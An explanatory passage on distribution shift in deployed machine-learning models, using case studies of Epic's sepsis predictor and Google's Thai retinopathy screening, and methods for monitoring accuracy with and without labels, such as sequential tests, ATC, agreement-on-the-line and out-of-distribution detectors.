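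Tests before deployment can't show how much accuracy a model will lose, even though Accuracy on the Line shows that standard accuracy predicts accuracy under shift very closely on ImageNetV2. Researchers need labelled examples of the shifted data to fit the line relating the two, so they have already measured the loss by then. Without such examples from a new hospital, nobody knows whether standard accuracy will be a good guide there, as on ImageNetV2, or a poor one, as on the tissue images. Stanford HAI also warns that choosing models by tests that don't reflect their intended use may reinforce reliance on spurious cues.

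The evidence is most mixed on whether a model's confidence is reliable. Ensembles and newer pretrained models are often better calibrated under shift, but confidence is still unreliable in some important cases. Intensive-care models, for example, did badly on emergency admissions without becoming much less certain. A hospital can't tell whether its model has this problem without checking some of its predictions.

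### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis from patients' records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, which was substantially worse than Epic had reported. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

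Distribution shift explains only part of this. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could partly detect when a doctor already suspected an infection.

The Epic sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital that measured the model's errors would have found the problem without knowing which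 of these factors caused it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, after each system had fine-tuned the model on its own records. The new version did better than the old one at every site, but results still varied widely between sites. In the table, the threshold is the score, out of 100, at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

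| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests roughly matched the average across sites but didn't show how much sites differed. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every health system to run its own validation.

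Their study also illustrates how a model can change the data used to judge it. They counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The model would then appear more accurate than it is. The rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, which suggests this effect was small.

### Google's retinopathy system in Thailand

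Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist to assess their eye photographs. Google built a model that could assess the photographs in under 10 minutes and was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system at 11 Thai clinics. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and made it reject poor ones. Nurses often took the photographs in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to see a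 specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays.

Accuracy measured only on the photographs a system accepts leaves out the ones it rejects. If a system rejects 20% of photographs and is 90% accurate on the rest, only 72% of all photographs get a correct answer immediately.

The model itself seems to have worked well on the photographs it could read. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. In detecting sight-threatening disease, the model was 94.7% accurate and caught 91.4% of cases, while retina specialists were 93.5% accurate and caught 84.8%. The study excluded patients whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph.

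The Thai case is therefore weak evidence that accuracy falls in use, but good evidence that people need to monitor how a system works after deployment. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that because of what the team observed, it changed its procedure to have eye specialists review each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before anyone sent the patient elsewhere.

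### Could something else replace monitoring?

Collecting more varied data is the best-supported way to reduce the loss, but monitoring is still needed because a hospital can buy new scanners after the model is finished.

A developer could also restrict the model to conditions in which it has been tested. Both clinical systems did this to some extent. Google's system rejected poor photographs, and Epic's second model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before a reliable score was available. Restrictions also work only for conditions that the software can recognise. It can easily reject a blurred photograph, but records from a new mix of patients may look normal.

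Periodic retraining can help even when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. But it requires recent labelled cases, which a hospital would also use to measure errors. A retrained model can be worse than its predecessor, so someone has to test it. The four health systems had all fine-tuned Epic's model on local records but still had very different thresholds and error rates.

### Adapting the model during use

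Test-time adaptation avoids the need for labels by adjusting the model to the unlabelled inputs it receives. The most common approach is entropy minimisation. The entropy of a prediction measures how undecided it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 prediction has 0.33, and a completely certain one has zero.

TENT, a widely used method, works on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature $z$:

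$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. TENT replaces them with the values from the current batch of inputs, which can correct for a simple change such as a camera that takes darker images. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the predictions. This second step assumes that more confident predictions are more often right.

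TENT works well on corrupted photographs. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. TENT raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the greatest strength. Replacing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone gained 12.2 points, so minimising entropy added only about one point. Each method lowered accuracy on 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of type and strength, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast that the original model already handled well.

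Natural shifts gave much less consistent results. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained networks on some face datasets and tested eight adaptation methods on others. Besides TENT, the table includes SHOT and T3A. SHOT keeps the final layer fixed and retrains the rest of the network, partly by treating the model's own predictions as labels. T3A leaves the network unchanged and updates a reference point for each class, using the test inputs on which the network is most confident.

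| Training data → test data | No adaptation | TENT | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet → FERPlus | 58.8% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| RAF-DB → FERPlus | 74.5% | 74.9% | 60.3% | 75.6% |
| FERPlus → AffectNet | 41.8% | 39.7% | 53.2% | 43.2% |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 81.0% | 80.4% | 67.1% | 79.8% |
| FERPlus and AffectNet → RAF-DB | 77.0% | 80.4% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| RAF-DB and FERPlus → AffectNet | 46.8% | 44.4% | 50.7% | 41.1% |

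Across the study's nine shifted pairings, TENT's average gain was only 0.6 points. One likely reason is that these networks normalise each input separately, so they have no stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to replace. Replacing those values had supplied most of the gain on CIFAR-10. SHOT gained 11 points in one case and lost 14 in another. Even without a shift, it cut accuracy on RAF-DB from 92.9% to 69.7%.

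Turnbull and colleagues found that TENT did best when the new data had cleaner labels than the training data, and SHOT did best when the labels were noisier. A hospital would need to know whether its new data had cleaner or noisier labels than the training data before choosing a method.

Entropy minimisation can also fail completely, because a model that gives every input the same answer with total certainty has an entropy of zero. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to two others, where about half of the images showed tumours. At one hospital, the share of images that the network labelled as tumours rose from 37% to 48%, close to the true figure. At the other, the share fell from 15% to zero.

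Their explanation is that the second shift had moved many tumour images to the normal side of the class boundary before adaptation began. The network then grew more confident about this mixed group and classified more tumours as normal. They propose weighting each prediction in inverse proportion to how often the model predicts that class. With 85% normal and 15% tumour predictions, the weights are about 0.6 and 3.3. This weighting prevented collapse in their tests.

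Adaptation may go wrong without anyone noticing. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) warns that entropy minimisation can silently ruin a model when the inputs in a batch are too similar, and that it is impractical to tell whether adaptation is helping without labels. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, found that the only consistently good ways to choose adaptation settings used either some labelled test examples or the pretraining data. Adaptation may still be worth using, but a model that adapts after deployment needs more monitoring than a fixed one.

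### Legal and official requirements

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices, to monitor them after they go on sale. Providers must have a written plan and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Much of this data must come from the organisations that use the system, since a software company doesn't normally know which patients turned out to be ill. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

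In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. A gradual rise in missed diagnoses might never appear in these reports, because nobody would connect a single missed case with the software. In September 2025, the Food and Drug Administration asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use and detect when it declines. The request created no new duty.

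The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations monitor how a system behaves in use. It also recommends that they give users a way to report problems and override the system's outputs, and that they plan how to respond to incidents or withdraw the system.

### The safety argument and the main objection

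Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made an early version of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which lists robustness to distributional shift among five practical research problems. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous. They were especially concerned about confident mistakes. A classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it, or a program controlling a power grid might overload it after wrongly concluding that a region was short of power.

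Researchers have discussed ways for a model to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously, for instance by asking a person. Later results on confidence suggest that models can't yet do this reliably, which strengthens the case for outside checks.

The power grid also illustrates the main objection to monitoring, which is that it finds harm only after it has begun. Likewise, a hospital can discover a rise in missed cases only after those cases have been missed.

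Monitoring can start before the model affects anyone. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 screening sites in London where the AI system processed real mammograms without influencing care. Meanwhile, researchers watched for distribution shifts and adjusted the system's operating point, the score at which it recommends recalling a patient.

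Suppose a developer reports an error rate of 10%, but the model is wrong on 20% of the first 300 patients in a silent trial. The margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so the hospital can be confident that the developer's figure doesn't apply there. Rare conditions take longer to check, because measuring the share of missed sepsis cases with the same precision would require 300 patients with sepsis. Michigan had about that many in a month, but a small hospital might need years.

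A silent trial can't reveal a shift that happens after it ends. The harm from such a shift depends on how quickly someone notices it. If a model handles 200 patients a day and its error rate rises from 10% to 20%, it makes 20 extra errors a day, or 60 in three days and 1,200 in two months. Without monitoring, the errors may continue for years. Epic's first model was on the market for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025.

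This reply is convincing for harms that build up one case at a time, but it fails for a single irreversible event such as the overloaded power grid, where even a good record of past errors gives little protection. In those cases, a person or a separate safety system must be able to block the action before it happens.

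## What can monitoring detect without true labels?

The simplest way to monitor a model is to take a random sample of its recent predictions, find out the correct answers and count the errors. This works under any kind of shift, and it often takes only a few hundred labels.

Suppose a model was 90% accurate before deployment, and a hospital wants to know if its accuracy falls to 85%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if accuracy is still 90%, and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall. The number of labels it needs is

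$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15}}{0.9 - 0.85}\right)^2 \approx 250$$

A standard normal variable falls below 1.645 with 95% probability and below 0.842 with 80% probability. The hospital should raise an alarm if the model gets fewer than about 87% of the sample right. Detecting a drop in accuracy to 80% takes about 70 labels, but detecting a drop to 88% takes about 1,470.

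The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of patients, so a model used on thousands of patients can be checked by sampling a small share of them. But if a group makes up 5% of patients, a sample of 250 will contain only about 12 of its members, too few to reveal most problems in that group.

### Checking repeatedly

That calculation is for a single test. If the hospital repeats the test every week with new labels, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%, even if accuracy never changes. The hospital could divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the 52 tests, but it would then need about 600 labels a week to keep the same chance of detecting the fall in accuracy.

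Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this problem by accumulating evidence from one check to the next. After each new label, their program updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the model's error rate in use. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is an upper bound on the original error rate and $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the hospital is willing to tolerate. The bounds limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks.

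This protection makes the test less sensitive. In one of their simulations, $U$ was about 2.5 percentage points above the error rate measured on 1,000 held-out examples. If the margin were the same, the measured error rate 10% and the tolerance 5 points, the alarm would go off only when $L_t$ passed 17.5%. A true rise to 17% would almost never trigger it. Larger rises are also detected sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay varies inversely with the increase in the model's average loss.

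Because the test measures errors, it raises no alarm for harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran it on a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the alterations they tried, only moving the digit within the picture was consistently harmful, though it looks like the mildest one to a person.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a test based on betting. The program scores how badly the model's prediction fits each new labelled example, then calculates the share $p$ of examples with higher scores. If nothing has changed, $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The program starts with a stake of 1 and bets that $p$ is not evenly spread in this way. One possible bet multiplies the stake by $1.5 - p$. This factor averages 1 if nothing has changed, but the stake grows if new examples keep fitting badly. Fourteen examples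 in a row with $p = 0.1$ would multiply it by $1.4^{14}$, or about 111. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches $c$ is at most $1/c$, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

The standard form of this test reacts to all changes in the data, including harmless ones. WATCH reweights the earlier examples to match the new mix of inputs, so the test need not raise an alarm when, for example, a sepsis model is used on more young adults than before. A companion test uses only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm and the companion test doesn't, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

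Apart from that companion test, these methods all need labels, although the labels can arrive late.

### Why labels are often late or missing

It may take years to learn whether a patient with a clear scan had an early cancer. Other labels each take an expert's time. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labeling is especially burdensome when the data keep changing, because old labels are then a poor guide to current accuracy.

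The model's decisions can also determine which labels arrive. If doctors order a follow-up test only for patients the model flags, the hospital learns how many alerts were false but not how many cases the model missed.

### Why no label-free method always works

In the earlier clinic example, 5% of patients have flu in June, and fever with a cough occurs in 80% of flu patients and 10% of others. A simple model predicts flu for everyone with both symptoms. Later, the share of patients with both symptoms rises from 13.5% to 31%. This could be a flu wave, or the clinic may have started treating many patients without these symptoms by phone instead of in person.

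| | June | Flu wave | Phone appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever and a cough | 13.5% | 31% | 31% |
| Share of those who have flu | 30% | 77% | 30% |
| Share of other patients who have flu | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Model's accuracy | 89.5% | 87% | 77% |

A label-free monitor receives only the inputs and the model's predictions, which have the same distribution during the flu wave as after the change in appointments. Whatever the monitor calculates, it is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in either case, even though the model loses 2.5 points of accuracy during the flu wave and 12 points after the change in appointments.

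More detailed records might separate these two cases, but Garg and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be calculated only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine the new relation between inputs and labels. If the clinic knows that it faces a flu wave, it can calculate the new accuracy by reweighting its June records so that 30% of the patients have flu. If it knows that only the appointments have changed, it can reweight the records by symptom instead. The clinic can't determine from the inputs alone which reweighting is correct.

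### Testing whether the data have changed

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data are likely to have come from the same distribution. Photographs have too many pixels for such tests to work well directly, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to reduce each picture to a few numbers first. The best overall was to use the probabilities from the classifier itself. For each class, the test finds the largest gap

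$$Z = \max_z \, \big| F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z) \big|$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of pictures to which the classifier gives a probability of at most $z$ for that class. If 20% of old pictures and 35% of new ones have a probability of at most 0.1 for "cat", the gap at that point is 0.15. Ten classes mean ten tests, so each uses a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to keep the total below 5%.

Rabanser and colleagues tried this on many altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. It detected 82% of the largest shifts from 100 images, but only 54% of the smallest even with 10,000.

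A detected shift need not be harmful. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on objects photographed from one 180-degree range of angles and evaluated it on views from the other. A test for shift detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The shift test also found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. With enough data, such a test will detect differences too small to matter. It will also miss a harmful change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same.

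Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest using a few labels to judge whether a shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to tell new inputs from old ones, and an expert labels the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the new pictures.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

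Garg and colleagues developed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy directly. The developer first finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of validation examples with confidence below $t$ equals the model's error rate on them. The estimated error rate on new inputs is then the share of them with confidence below $t$.

If the model is 90% accurate on the validation data, the developer sets $t$ so that 10% of validation cases fall below it. If 25% of cases in use fall below $t$, the method predicts 75% accuracy.

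The method assumes that, after the shift, the number of correct predictions below the threshold still equals the number of wrong predictions above it. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 new predictions fall below the threshold, so the method estimates an accuracy of 75%. If 150 of those 250 are wrong and 100 are right, the estimate is exact when 100 of the 750 predictions above the threshold are also wrong. If 200 of the 750 are wrong, the true accuracy is 65%.

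ATC often works well. On natural shifts of ImageNet, the best version's estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 points for estimates that used the model's average confidence. Both figures are after temperature scaling.

The estimates were much worse when familiar classes contained new subgroups, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. On a dataset of 17 kinds of living things, the average error was 4.2 points for shifts within the original subgroups and 11.4 points for new subgroups. On a dataset of 26 kinds of objects, the corresponding errors were 10.3 and 18.3 points.

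Garg and colleagues also analysed a toy problem with one reliable feature and one spurious cue. They proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly when only the strength of the spurious cue changes, for any classifier that makes some use of the reliable feature. But if the reliable feature loses its strongest values, ATC overestimates accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two networks agree on an input when they give the same answer, so measuring their rate of agreement requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when networks' accuracy under shift is linearly related to their standard accuracy, their agreement under shift has nearly the same linear relationship to their agreement on standard data.

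The method first measures how often each pair of networks agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones. It then fits a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale and applies that line to a model's standard accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

For ImageNetV2, the agreement rates give $a = 0.972$ and $b = -0.274$. A model with 80% standard accuracy should therefore score about 70.7% on the new images. The line fitted to the models' actual accuracies gives 68.7%, so the label-free estimate is 2 points too high.

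Users can partly check the method by seeing whether the agreement rates lie close to a line. The table gives this fit and the average errors, in percentage points, of ATC and a refined version of the method.

| Shifted data | Fit of agreement line ($R^2$) | Error, agreement | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
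| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

A developer who saw the poor fit on the tissue and camera-trap images would have known not to trust the estimates there. A good fit is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because if the correct labels changed while the inputs stayed the same, accuracy would fall but the agreement rates would remain on their line. The match between the two lines is also an empirical pattern, which Baek and colleagues found only in neural networks and not in older methods such as random forests.

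The method needs at least three models, but a developer can use versions saved during a single training run. With these, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, another repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

### Do these estimates work on other data?

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten label-free predictors of accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They counted a predictor as effective if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

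| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Effective predictors (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

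ATC and agreement were among the four best predictors overall, but neither was reliable on every dataset. On the tissue images, a hospital that used the agreement method to choose the model with the highest predicted accuracy would tend to get one of the worse models.

The last three datasets contain only the group on which models usually do worst because of a spurious cue. Yu and colleagues think the predictors failed there because the models were overconfident. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may label a blond man "not blond" with high confidence. To check whether the predictors would fail on any narrow group, Yu and colleagues also predicted accuracy separately for each class in PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets. The five predictors had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, so the spurious cues were probably responsible for the earlier failures.

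These correlations compare different models on the same data, but a hospital usually wants to follow one model over time. The correlations therefore don't directly measure how well a predictor would detect a fall in that model's accuracy.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also score each input separately and send a person the ones that look unfamiliar. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Most detectors use either the model's confidence or the distance between the model's internal features for an input and those for the training data.

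In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 such detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The unfamiliar inputs came from eight datasets with none of ImageNet's classes. Detection tended to improve with model accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then got slightly worse on average. Training techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending images, can make the network represent familiar and unfamiliar inputs more similarly.

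No detector was best for every model. The particular combination of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in results, more than either did alone. A developer who changes how a model is trained should therefore retest the detector.

Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether detectors confuse unfamiliar images with familiar ones that the model misclassifies. The simplest detector, which uses the model's highest predicted probability, separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUC of 0.91, but from misclassified ones with an AUC of 0.68. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 in both cases. But its AUC for identifying mistakes on familiar images was 0.50, the same as guessing.

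Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on ordinary classifiers have a more basic flaw, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. High uncertainty means that an input's features don't clearly favour one of those classes, not that the input comes from a different distribution. A cat–dog classifier may be uncertain about a blurred picture of a cat, yet confidently label an aeroplane a dog because it happens to have features that the classifier associates strongly with dogs.

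In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then received pictures of dogs. A detector based on feature distance identified the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUC of only 0.54. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two animals overlapped.

Using the features better improves detection only if the developer knows what kind of unfamiliar data to expect. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised a distance-based detector's AUC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar data. The directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

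This argument convincingly limits what such detectors can guarantee, but they can still be useful. With AUCs of around 0.9, they can catch many pictures of entirely new kinds of object. They are much less suited to detecting subtler changes in a hospital's patients.

Even benchmark scores need checking. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.33 for one detector on a set of documents, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class had been in the training data, and removing it and retraining raised the AUC to 0.91.

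### Confident mistakes

ATC, tests on a classifier's outputs and many detectors of unfamiliar inputs depend on the model's probabilities. If a shift causes mistakes without lowering confidence, these methods may detect little change. When Ulmer and colleagues corrupted a measurement in intensive-care records, most of the models they tested became more confident, so ATC would probably have predicted higher accuracy on the corrupted records than on the originals.

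Better-calibrated models should make such methods more reliable. On PACS, Yu and colleagues found that ATC ranked models more accurately when they started from CLIP than from ordinary supervised pretraining. They suggest that the CLIP models were less overconfident. Comparing several models avoids relying on any one model's confidence, but models trained on the same data can learn the same spurious cue and give the same wrong answer.

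Another option is to model the inputs without using the classifier. Ulmer and colleagues tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then reconstructs it, and treated large reconstruction errors as a warning sign. Unlike most of the classifiers, the autoencoder gave stronger warnings as they corrupted a measurement more severely, but it failed to flag most of the unfamiliar patient groups.

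An alarm from a label-free monitor is a good reason to label more cases, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that accuracy hasn't dropped. Even without an alarm, a hospital should label a random sample that includes confident predictions. If it checks only uncertain predictions, it will miss confident errors, which these monitors are least able to detect.
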